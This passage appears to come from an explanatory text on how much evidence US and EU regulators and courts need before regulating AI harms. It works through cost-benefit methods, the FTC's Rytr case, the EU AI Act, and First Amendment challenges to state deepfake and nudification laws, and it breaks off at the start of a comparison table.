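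The detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, which OMB (2003) issued as guidance under Clinton's order. An agency first describes the baseline, what would happen without the rule. It then estimates how the rule and its main alternatives would change that. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

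The reinstated circular requires agencies to discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. Preventing $100 of harm ten years from now is worth $74 today at 3% and $51 at 7%. The rate therefore matters a lot for harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of skills.

Trump's order also told agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules in the 2025 fiscal year, minus savings from repeals, well below zero. A cap like this ignores benefits, so an agency with a rule that costs $40 million and has $200 million in benefits would still have to offset the $40 million with savings from repeals.

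A second order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science," issued in May 2025, directs agencies to rely on science that is reproducible, falsifiable, transparent about its errors and uncertainties, and reviewed by impartial peers. It also discourages them from relying on very unlikely or "overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent. This guidance on scenarios resembles the European Commission's warning about worst-case assumptions. But the US order does not specify how much evidence a rule needs, and an official who dislikes a rule could call almost any estimate of a new harm too precautionary.

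In practice, agencies often leave numbers out. In the 2023 fiscal year, OMB reviewed 30 major rules, excluding those that mainly transferred federal money. Of these, 36.7% lacked figures for costs or benefits, according to The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026). Benefits are missing more often than costs. In a study of education regulations that the article cites, 71% of the analyses gave a dollar value for costs and only 4% gave one for benefits.

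Uncertainty does not always excuse an agency from giving an estimate. The Securities and Exchange Commission once argued that it had no reliable way to estimate the cost of a rule on mutual funds. A federal appeals court replied that the agency had to choose the most plausible estimate and, if necessary, "hazard a guess."

### Break-even analysis of the fake-reviews rule

Break-even analysis is useful when officials know roughly what a rule would cost but not how much good it would do. They calculate the smallest benefit that would cover the cost, then ask whether the rule is likely to achieve it. The Food and Drug Administration used this method in 2015 for a food-safety rule, because outbreaks of food poisoning are too sporadic to predict.

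A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on fake consumer reviews illustrates how an agency calculates costs and benefits. The FTC, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, adopted the rule in August 2024 and published its analysis in the Federal Register (2024). The rule covers fake reviews written by people or by AI systems.

The FTC's lower estimate of the harm starts with online sales of $1.119 trillion a year. The FTC assumed that about 10% of products had manipulated reviews, but that these products were much cheaper than average, so that they made up only 1.9% of sales, or $21.26 billion. It added $34.1 billion in sales by businesses such as restaurants and hotels. It then assumed that honest reviews would make consumers better off by 12 cents for each dollar of these sales:

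0.12 × ($21.26 billion + $34.1 billion) ≈ $6.64 billion a year

Over ten years, discounted at 7%, this comes to $57.03 billion. The FTC counted the whole sum as a benefit, which is generous, since some people will keep posting fake reviews despite the rule.

For the cost, the FTC considered a scenario in which every business with online reviews checks its practices once. A lawyer at each of 19,688 large companies would spend eight hours on this, at $70.08 an hour. The owners of 25.71 million small companies would spend one hour each, at $33.48. The total is about $872 million, nearly all of it for small companies. So the break-even point is

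$872 million / $57.03 billion ≈ 1.5%

The rule is worth its cost if it prevents at least 1.5% of the estimated harm. Even if the FTC overestimated the harm tenfold, preventing about 15% of the actual harm would be enough.

The same method can set a limit on unmeasured costs. The FTC did not quantify what companies might spend on reviewing their automated systems. If the rule prevented 5% of the harm, its benefits would be about $2.85 billion, so these extra costs could reach almost $2 billion before the rule stopped being worthwhile.

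None of this shows that the rule will prevent 1.5% of the harm. The calculation lets regulators ask whether the rule will stop more than a very small share of fake reviews, which is easier to answer than how many it will stop. It also does not show how much of the harm is due to AI, because the FTC's figures cover fake reviews of every kind. AI's share did not matter for a rule against posting fake reviews, but it did when the FTC tried to stop a company from selling a tool that could write them.

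### Benzene and broadcast profanity

Courts can also overturn a rule if the agency had too little evidence for it. The Supreme Court took a demanding approach in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. Benzene causes leukaemia, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace air limit from ten parts per million to one. OSHA's evidence of harm came mostly from much higher exposures. It reasoned that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

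The Court struck down the new limit. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA did not need scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

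This sets two thresholds, one for the size of the risk and one for the probability that it is that large. The probability threshold is fixed at just over 50%, whereas in the formula p > C/(eH) it is lower for cheaper rules. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. OSHA produced a numerical estimate of the risk and adopted the same limit of one part per million in 1987, seven years after losing the case.

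The Court was more lenient in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had long tolerated a single swear word in a live broadcast, but it changed its policy and found that two awards shows had broken the rules. A lower court faulted the FCC for having no evidence that an isolated expletive harms children. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 5–4. Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that a proper experiment would require exposing some children to indecent broadcasts for years while shielding others from all indecency. The FCC could instead rely on the reasonable judgment that children imitate what they hear. Scalia distinguished an agency's failure to collect readily available data from a court's demand for "the unobtainable."

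The two decisions are compatible partly because the statutes differed. Congress had already banned indecent broadcasts, so the FCC did not have to show that indecency was harmful enough to regulate. OSHA's statute, as Stevens read it, required a finding of significant risk. The benzene limit would also have required employers to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas the FCC did not fine Fox for the two broadcasts.

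Scalia's distinction between unobtainable and available evidence is helpful for AI harms, but it excuses agencies from collecting less evidence than it might seem to. An agency that worries about AI's effect on public trust over 20 years cannot run a controlled trial, but it can commission a survey or an experiment on one step of the mechanism. If it does neither, it has failed to collect available evidence.

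### The Rytr complaint

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, of unfair and deceptive practices. Rytr offered 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts and song lyrics, and since April 2021 it had offered "Testimonial & Review." A user chose a tone, typed a few words and received a review. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo" and received a review written as if by a delighted dog owner, which said the dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

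The FTC argued that such reviews would almost certainly be false if anyone posted them, because the details came from the software, not the customer. It also had records of 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

The complaint made two charges. The first was that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people. The second was unfairness, for which federal law has a three-part test. A practice is unfair only if

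- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The third part is a small cost-benefit analysis. The FTC argued that the tool would "pollute the marketplace" with fake reviews, that shoppers could not recognize them, and that it had little or no legitimate use. Truth in Advertising's *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) supported the case, pointing out that users could get a review without entering anything about their own experience. Rytr agreed to a settlement that banned it from selling any service for generating reviews. The FTC announced that the Commission made the settlement final in December 2024 by a 3–2 vote.

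Both dissenters objected that the FTC had not identified one published review written with Rytr's tool. On the unfairness charge, Holyoak (2024) argued in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the majority had treated drafts as finished reviews, although customers might have corrected them first. She wrote that "unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm." She also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. Honest customers could save time, and readers would gain from reviews that nobody would otherwise have written. Even an inaccurate draft might help, for example by reminding a dog owner reviewing a shampoo to mention that it had made shedding worse.

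Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, focused on the deception charge. He argued that people can also misuse pencils, printers and word processors, so a seller should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. He agreed that a tool with no legitimate use could be illegal, but saw no evidence that Rytr's was one. He also called regulating AI premature because nobody yet understood the technology's potential, and he considered that ignorance "a reason to stay our hand."

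Holyoak's demand for proof goes further than the statute, which also covers practices that are "likely" to cause injury. Someone who generated about 1,260 reviews a day for replica handbags probably planned to post them and probably did not edit each one carefully. Holyoak acknowledged in a footnote that some of these drafts would probably have been fake if used. But the complaint does not report how many customers generated only a few reviews, so no one could tell whether a ban would mostly stop fraud or mostly inconvenience honest people. The evidence better supported a monthly limit on reviews per customer, which would have blocked the heaviest users and barely affected the others.

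### Why the FTC set the settlement aside

By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and only he and one other commissioner remained. They voted 2–0 to cancel the settlement, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives a legal reason and a policy reason.

The FTC found that the complaint did not describe a violation. The unfairness claim lacked facts showing that Rytr's tool had caused substantial injury or was likely to, and it offered no evidence, "empirical or even qualitative," that the tool had almost no legitimate use. The deception claim did not allege that Rytr knew of any misuse. The most important gap was that the complaint did not allege that Rytr's customers had posted any fake reviews, because a review that is never posted cannot mislead a shopper. The FTC did not determine whether customers had posted any.

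This evidence was probably obtainable in Scalia's sense. The FTC had the text of at least some of the reviews and the names of some of the businesses they praised, so it could have searched for the same sentences on public review sites. A few matches would have answered the dissenters' main objection to the injury claim, although the FTC would still have had to show what Rytr knew and weigh the tool's benefits.

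The FTC's policy reason for reopening the Rytr case was the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In it, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and try to remove any that "unduly burden AI innovation." Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to carry out that instruction. The plan did not change the legal test, so it would not have made Rytr's conduct lawful if the complaint had documented a thousand published fakes and Rytr's knowledge of them.

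The FTC connected the two reasons by arguing that an order not based on a violation protects nobody, so any burden it imposes is undue. It gave no estimate of that burden. Rytr had already withdrawn the feature before the FTC announced the settlement in 2024, and the order applied only to Rytr. Other developers might still have avoided similar products for fear of facing similar orders, as Holyoak argued, but the FTC offered no evidence that any had. The FTC therefore asserted a harm without evidence, which is what it had faulted the earlier majority for doing.

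No court ruled on the case. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the outcome as a move from pursuing tools that could produce fake reviews to pursuing the people who publish them. The FTC also wrote to remind companies of the 2024 rule. Publication is easier to prove because a posted review is itself evidence, but under this approach investigators may have to find thousands of posters instead of one supplier.

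### California's automated-decision rules

California requires a formal economic assessment of any state regulation with an impact of more than $50 million. The California Privacy Protection Agency had to produce one for a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions. The part on automated decisions was meant to ensure that people knew when software was being used to evaluate them, such as for a job or a loan, and could opt out or find out how it worked.

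In its 2024 assessment, the agency estimated that the whole package would cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It estimated that preventing cybercrime would bring benefits of $1.5 billion in the first year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. The agency described other gains, such as greater transparency and less discrimination, but did not give them a comparable dollar value. The large total is therefore weak evidence about whether the automated-decision rules were worthwhile on their own.

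A review by Capitol Matrix Consulting argued that the agency had understated the costs and overstated the benefits. The California Chamber of Commerce, which commissioned the review, represents businesses that would have to comply, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But a benefit that grows more than fortyfold in under a decade deserves scrutiny, since the estimate depends on how fast cybercrime would grow without the rules and how much of it audits would prevent.

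The agency narrowed the rules in 2025. An early draft covered software that substantially helped a person make a decision. The final version covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The agency also dropped its proposed requirements for behavioural advertising. It estimated that the narrower automated-decision rules would cost businesses $143 million in the first year instead of $834 million, and that about 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to meet the automated-decision requirements.

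The agency knew how much money the change would save but had no similar figure for the protection people would lose. The change saved businesses $691 million in the first year, or about $18 for each Californian. A break-even calculation would have helped officials judge whether the protections they removed were worth that much, given how many job applicants and borrowers would no longer receive a notice and what those people might have done with one. The calculation might still have favoured the narrower rules, because notices are worth little if nobody reads them.

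### Does counting distort decisions?

Critics of cost-benefit analysis argue that effects with a dollar value crowd out those without one. A rule's costs are usually money and working hours, while its benefits may be things like dignity, trust or a prevented disaster. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* adds that the standard techniques were designed for harms whose probability can be estimated with reasonable confidence. Hypothesized AI harms often have neither a dollar value nor a reliable probability.

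Critics can point to recent US environmental policy on harms that scientists have studied for decades. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a dollar value on the harm from ozone and fine particles, on the grounds that their health effects are too uncertain. Gerrard (2026), in *Bad Faith Disregard of Benefits and Science in Federal Environmental Deregulation*, accuses the administration of often disregarding uncertain benefits while counting costs. Farber (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Regulatory Blind Spots*. If uncertainty is enough to exclude fine particles from the calculation, it would also exclude any effect of AI on trust or skills.

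Defenders reply that officials make trade-offs whether or not they write them down, and that hidden trade-offs are harder to challenge. University of Chicago law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, quoted in The Regulatory Review, warn that missing numbers can lead to too much regulation as well as too little, because an agency may justify a rule by unmeasured benefits without knowing whether they exceed its costs. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) argues that the method has increasingly supported protective rules, and that courts have reinforced this by requiring agencies to give reasons. The air-pollution example also partly supports the defenders, because critics can make such precise objections only by drawing on the value of cleaner air published in earlier analyses.

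Repealing a rule should require the same cost-benefit analysis as adopting one. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro criticizes a White House memo that lets agencies skip this analysis for some deregulation. The costs of repeal include the harms that the old rule was preventing.

The defenders have the better argument as long as agencies treat costs and benefits alike. An agency that gives a range for a rule's cost should also give one for its benefit, even if that range is very wide. An agency that cannot do so can at least publish the break-even point. The critics are right that this will not stop an official who wants a particular answer, and that readers tend to remember a total and forget the unmeasured effects listed below it.

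### The labelling bill in a cost-benefit analysis

Suppose an agency had to analyse the proposal to label AI-generated news images, and knew that labels cost $40 million over ten years but had no figure for the damage that distrust does. If 100 million people read the outlets concerned, the rule breaks even when greater trust is worth 40 cents to each reader over the decade, or four cents a year.

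Dividing a cost among enough people can make almost any rule look cheap, so the agency should ask how many readers the labels would affect. Suppose an experiment found that labels made 2% of readers more willing to believe genuine photographs. The benefit would then have to average $20 for each of those two million people. It might come from a few serious cases, such as readers who believe a photograph of an approaching wildfire and leave in time. US agencies have typically valued preventing a death at more than $10 million, so preventing four deaths in ten years would cover the cost.

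The baseline could also change the result. If the largest outlets already label AI images voluntarily, the rule would add labels only at smaller ones. The benefit calculation would then exclude most readers, but many of the costs might remain because small outlets would have to buy software and train staff.

A ban would cost $200 million, or $2 per reader, so the protection it adds beyond the label's would have to be worth at least $1.60 to each reader. Supporters of the ban would need evidence about this added protection, such as an experiment comparing readers who see labelled AI images with readers who see none. Such an experiment is feasible, so the agency could not cite the Fox case to justify skipping it. But the agency could reasonably rely on judgment about whether the effect would last ten years.

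## What does rights-based regulation require?

Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough gain for some people can justify a loss for others. Rights-based regulation limits these trades by protecting rights such as privacy and freedom of speech even when violating them would benefit other people more. This can lower or raise the amount of evidence a rule needs. A government may forbid a practice that violates someone's right without measuring the total damage, because the violation is itself the harm. But the government needs more evidence than it otherwise would if the rule would restrict someone's right.

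### The EU ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a call centre may not use software that analyses employees' voices to detect boredom.

In the Act's preamble, legislators expressed "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems. People show emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person does not always show them the same way. The legislators concluded that the systems may discriminate and intrude on people's rights. They added that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, so the results could lead to unfair treatment. They did not estimate how many workers or pupils such systems had harmed.

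The argument does not depend on that number, and to some extent it holds even if the science is unsettled. A worker may suffer for a feeling she never had if the software is inaccurate, and even accurate software reveals to her employer something she was entitled to keep private. A study showing that the software had improved would answer only the first objection.

Rights-based regulation still requires evidence showing what a system does and that it interferes with a right. Most rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights can also be limited proportionately, and the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business as well as privacy. The exceptions for medicine and safety in the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education suggest that legislators considered the technology's possible benefits. They allowed it elsewhere under the rules for high-risk systems, even though the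 scientific doubts are the same. One possible reason for the stricter rule at work is that an employee may have to choose between being monitored and losing her job, whereas a shopper can usually leave.

This way of justifying a rule is open to abuse, because a legislator can redescribe almost any harm as a violation of rights. She could announce a "right to a trustworthy media environment" and claim to need no evidence about trust. One safeguard is to accept only rights that the law already recognizes, and to require that the practice interfere with an actual person's right. Many hypothesized AI harms would not qualify. For example, an illustrator has no right to a client's next commission, and making a reader more suspicious of photographs does not by itself violate her rights.

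### Fundamental-rights impact assessments

The AI Act also requires some organizations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The requirement covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

Suppose a welfare office wants to use AI to help decide who receives a benefit. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and what specific harms they might suffer. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and what the office will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The office then reports the results to a regulator.

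An assessment like this can reveal harms that a total would not show. Imagine that the system wrongly refuses 100 of 10,000 applicants, an error rate of 1%. If 50 of those 100 belong to a linguistic minority with only 500 applicants, the error rate for that minority is 10%. The total would be 100 however the errors were distributed, but this distribution may give the minority a discrimination claim.

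The Act does not require the office to show that the benefits exceed the harms, and the office assesses a system it already wants to use. The office could fill in every heading with guesses. The Digital Omnibus also postpones these assessments, along with other duties for high-risk systems, so they will not produce much evidence soon.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Rights raise the evidence threshold when they belong to the people a rule would restrict. In the United States, the right at issue is most often freedom of speech, which the First Amendment protects.

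American judges use two main tests for laws that restrict speech. They usually apply strict scrutiny when a law singles out speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Judges apply intermediate scrutiny to many laws that affect speech regardless of its content. Such a law need only serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The government bears the burden of proof under both tests.

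*Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) dealt mainly with how much evidence intermediate scrutiny requires. Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it feared that the companies would drop them and free television would decline. About 40% of households with a television did not have cable. In the lead opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural," and that the law would materially relieve them. He accepted that legislators often have to predict events without complete data. But the government had not shown that broadcasters were in serious trouble, so the Court sent the case back for more evidence.

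After 18 months of further fact-finding, the Court upheld the law 5–4 in 1997. In one survey before Congress, 280 of 912 broadcast stations reported that cable systems had dropped or refused to carry them. The law's burden was also small, since 94.5% of cable systems complied without dropping any programming. The justices asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether it was right about the future of television.

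In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), the US Supreme Court explained why some harms need less proof than others. Missouri limited donations to candidates, and a lower court had struck down the limits because the state had not shown that large donations were causing corruption there. The Court reversed 6–3. Justice David Souter wrote that the evidence required "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised." The idea that large donations can corrupt politicians, or appear to, was neither new nor implausible, so an affidavit from a state senator, some newspaper reports and a referendum in which 74% of voters supported limits were enough. Souter added that the Court had never accepted "mere conjecture," a limit close to the one EU judges set in the Pfizer case.

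Nixon's standard is awkward for AI rules because their supporters usually stress how new the danger is. A state that wants to rely on thin evidence would do better to describe a fake recording of a candidate as a kind of forgery, which people have understood for centuries. It would have more difficulty with the newer and less obvious theory that large numbers of harmless AI images make people doubt genuine ones.

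### Violent games and confidence in judges

The Court was much more demanding in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where it applied strict scrutiny to a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to children. California relied on psychological studies linking such games to aggression. The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link, but argued that under *Turner* legislators could make a reasonable prediction.

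Justice Antonin Scalia replied that *Turner* involved intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, California "bears the risk of uncertainty," and "ambiguous proof will not suffice." Most of the studies were correlational, so they did not show that violent games caused aggression; aggressive children might have preferred those games. The measured effects were also small, such as making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. One of the state's own experts had found similar effects from television and Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict, and this made the law look arbitrary. Two years earlier, Scalia had let the FCC rely on common sense about children who hear swearing, but he was not deciding a First Amendment claim then.

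The Court struck down the law 7–2. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, listed many studies on both sides and thought judges should defer to elected legislators when experts disagree. His argument has some force, since judges are not well placed to assess psychology experiments. But if a dispute among experts were always enough to justify a law, a legislature could restrict almost any unpopular entertainment by finding a few studies against it.

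Strict scrutiny does not always require studies. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a Florida rule that barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign donations. The rule was meant to preserve public confidence in judges. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that this confidence does not "lend itself to proof by documentary record," but he considered the state's interest in preserving it genuine and compelling. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that nobody had offered evidence that banning such requests would make people trust judges more.

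*Williams-Yulee* suggests that judges will accept a familiar harm without data if the rule leaves nearly all speech alone. Roberts relied on a very old worry about judges who ask for favours from people who may appear before them. The restriction was also narrow, because candidates could still write letters and give speeches, and their campaign committees could ask for money. Public confidence in judges is about as hard to measure as public trust in photographs, so the decision may help people who want rules against fake media, but a law that covers every AI-generated image would be harder to defend on the same grounds.

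### California's election deepfake law

California passed AB 2839 in 2024 to deal with election deepfakes, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI or other software. The law banned "materially deceptive" media that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, if it was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or chances of winning. It also covered some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Satirists could publish such material only with a disclaimer.

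Christopher Kohls, one of the plaintiffs, had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in eastern California applied strict scrutiny and struck down the law.

Mendez accepted that political deepfakes pose a risk to elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them, and he did not ask for proof that one had changed a result. California's legislators had cited real incidents, including robocalls in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. An expert for the state described research showing that deepfakes can influence voters' choices and their trust in elections, and may lead some people not to vote.

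The state lost because it could not show that narrower measures would fail. Mendez listed several:

- enforcing existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright
- covering only false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them
- covering only false statements about when, where and how to vote
- letting only candidates who had suffered harm sue, when AB 2839 let almost anyone who received the material do so
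- paying for public education, or relying on fact-checking and replies

California's expert said that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert answered that people were already using tools such as Community Notes, in which users of the social network X add corrections to posts. A platform can adopt a tool that does not work, and a correction that arrives after election day is useless. But California had the burden of proof, so the lack of evidence about whether such tools work in time counted against it. Further evidence that deepfakes are dangerous might have helped the state less than a study of how many people who saw an election deepfake also saw a correction before voting.

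Mendez was stricter about harm when California compared AB 2839 to the rules against defamation and fraud, which are exempt from strict scrutiny. He wrote that those rules generally require an actual injury, whereas AB 2839 covered speech that was only "reasonably likely" to cause one. He therefore accepted that a risk of harm could give the state a compelling interest, but not that it could exempt the law from strict scrutiny.

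He also rejected the disclaimer for satire. It would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that it "would kill the joke." California's other defence, that the law did not cover obvious parody, was weak because the state had also argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real.

The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. In March 2026, two free-speech groups filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom*, urging that court to uphold Mendez's decision. A district judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so another court could weigh the same evidence differently.

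### Montana's disclaimer law

Montana tried a lighter rule. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) explains that the state required a disclaimer on AI-generated election ads in the 60 days before an election if the ad depicted a candidate or party with the intent to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive voters. The bill's sponsor, Senator Janet Ellis, stressed that "It just requires disclosure" and did not prohibit anything, according to a report by the television station KTVQ.

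The political committee Accountability in State Government had sent flyers with photographs of three candidates altered to add details such as pride flags and preferred pronouns. The candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, and the committee sued. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters temporarily blocked Montana from enforcing its AI campaign ad law against the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports that the order allowed the committee and Bartel to run the ads they had planned for that autumn's legislative races.

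Watters's reasoning was similar to Mendez's. She found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a summary on AI Challenge Watch, a website that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws. She accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found that the law was not narrowly tailored to it.

Montana's legislators described the harm mostly as a possibility. In the preamble to *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications*, they called generative AI a threat to free and fair elections and wrote that it "may be used" to spread misinformation. As in California, the law was defeated for reasons other than the evidence of harm.

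Both states' laws were also one-sided. California's covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, although a voter can be deceived either way. Montana's similarly focused on attacks. Legislators may have thought that leaving out flattering fakes restricted less speech, but narrowing a rule by viewpoint does not help it in court, because judges are especially suspicious of laws that favour one point of view.

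### Minnesota's nudification law

Minnesota's law on "nudification" covers the use of AI to make realistic images that appear to show a real person naked. The state may seek up to $500,000 from a company each time the company lets someone use a product for this. The company is liable even if it did not intend or know about the misuse. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted on the law supported it, and it took effect on August 1, 2026.

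Elon Musk's company xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits images, sued five days before that. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case continues. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes him as writing that the state was protecting the public from "undisputed harm."

The evidence of harm was unusually concrete. The state's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes testimony from three women whose family friend had made fake sexual images of them and of more than 80 others. One of the women, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt. Legislators also received an estimate that a tool on a prominent social network had produced about 3 million realistic sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000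 of children. The estimate indicates the scale of the harm, but the testimony shows without any statistics that the harm occurred and what caused it, because each woman could identify the images, the man who made them and how the images affected her.

The company argued that the law covers too much, but did not contest the state's interest in preventing such images. According to Gizmodo, the company claims that pictures of shirtless men or an AI image of two politicians as sumo wrestlers could break the law. Minnesota replies that it regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone says, so only intermediate scrutiny should apply. If judges agree, the state will not have to show that it chose the least restrictive means.

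AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that Frank denied the request without discussing whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. His main reason was that the company had waited almost three months to sue, which suggested that it did not face urgent and irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, writes that the Eighth Circuit's review may settle what a company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable.

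### How much do identifiable victims explain?

Minnesota's ability to name its victims, rather than point only to voters in general, at best partly explains why it succeeded and California and Montana did not. The fake images in California and Montana also showed identifiable people, and three of them had complained to Montana's regulator.

Minnesota also has a 2023 law against deepfakes meant to influence elections, which protects voters from the same sort of diffuse harm as California's. The Eighth Circuit left that law in force too, in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a state legislator who challenged it waited 16 months before asking for an injunction. So both Minnesota laws have stayed in force at least partly because their opponents were slow, whereas Kohls sued California within minutes of the governor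 signing its law.

The courts also treat delay and urgency differently. Montana and California are in the Ninth Circuit. In the Montana case, Watters held that once the challengers had raised a serious First Amendment question, the other conditions for an injunction favoured them. Minnesota is in the Eighth Circuit, where, as the state's lawyers emphasize, a challenger must separately prove irreparable harm even if its free-speech claim is strong. The same lawsuit might have had a different early result in another state.

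Identifiable victims did matter to the evidence. They are a large part of why even xAI accepts that the harm is real, and Frank relied on that when he weighed the public interest. They may matter more once judges reach the constitutional question. Minnesota's law applies only to realistic images of identifiable people, which makes it easier to argue that the law targets actual injuries. The state can also explain why punishing individual users would not be enough. According to testimony cited in its brief, more than half of victims do not know who made the images, and the images are nearly impossible to remove once they spread. California lacked this sort of evidence about narrower means.

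But the fact that nudification has real victims does not justify every rule meant to protect them. The sumo wrestlers may not need protection, and a company that fears a $500,000 penalty may block many lawful images. A narrower law might cover only sexual images, or only companies that know about the misuse and fail to act. Minnesota will probably have to explain why those versions would protect fewer people, which it cannot do just by showing that nudification does great harm.

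### The labelling bill and rights

Rights could justify part of the bill to label AI-generated news images. Suppose an outlet publishes a realistic fake picture of a local councillor taking a bribe. The councillor has a claim to protection whether or not the picture affects anyone's trust in photography. A rule about fake images of identifiable people would therefore not need evidence about trust, but it would need evidence that a label protects the councillor better than existing defamation law does. An AI-generated picture of an empty flooded street violates no one's rights, so the case for labelling it still depends on its effect on readers.

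The bill also burdens publishers' rights, because it would force them to say something. American judges are fairly tolerant of required factual disclosures in advertising, but this bill covers news. Supporters could argue that it is neutral because it applies to AI images on any subject, but Mendez cited appeals-court precedent that even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech. A disclosure duty may therefore need very strong evidence, even though it looked like the lightest option when the only costs considered were software and staff time.

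Supporters would have to show that unlabelled images are an actual problem, that labels would reduce it, and that voluntary labelling, fact-checking or public education would not be enough. An experiment could compare these measures, so judges would have less reason than in *Williams-Yulee* to accept a claim about public confidence without data. The label would also have to be small. The EU's AI Act, which requires people to disclose deepfakes, lets the makers of obvious satire do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

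In the earlier calculation, labels were justified if the harm was more than 20% likely. If a judge counted each dollar of the rule's cost as four dollars because the rule burdens speech, the threshold would rise to 80%. At five dollars, it would reach 100%, and no evidence of the harm could justify labels. Judges do not calculate like this, but someone who wants strong protection for speech and someone who wants labels may agree about every fact and differ only about how heavily to count the burden on speech.

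A ban on AI-generated news images would be much harder to defend. It might pass the EU's proportionality test, but under strict scrutiny the legislature would have to prove that labels, an obvious narrower alternative, don't work.

The table compares what precautionary, cost-benefit and rights-based regulation require, with the two uses of rights in separate columns.

| | Precautionary | Cost-benefit | Rights as grounds | Rights as limits |
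|---|---|---|---|---|
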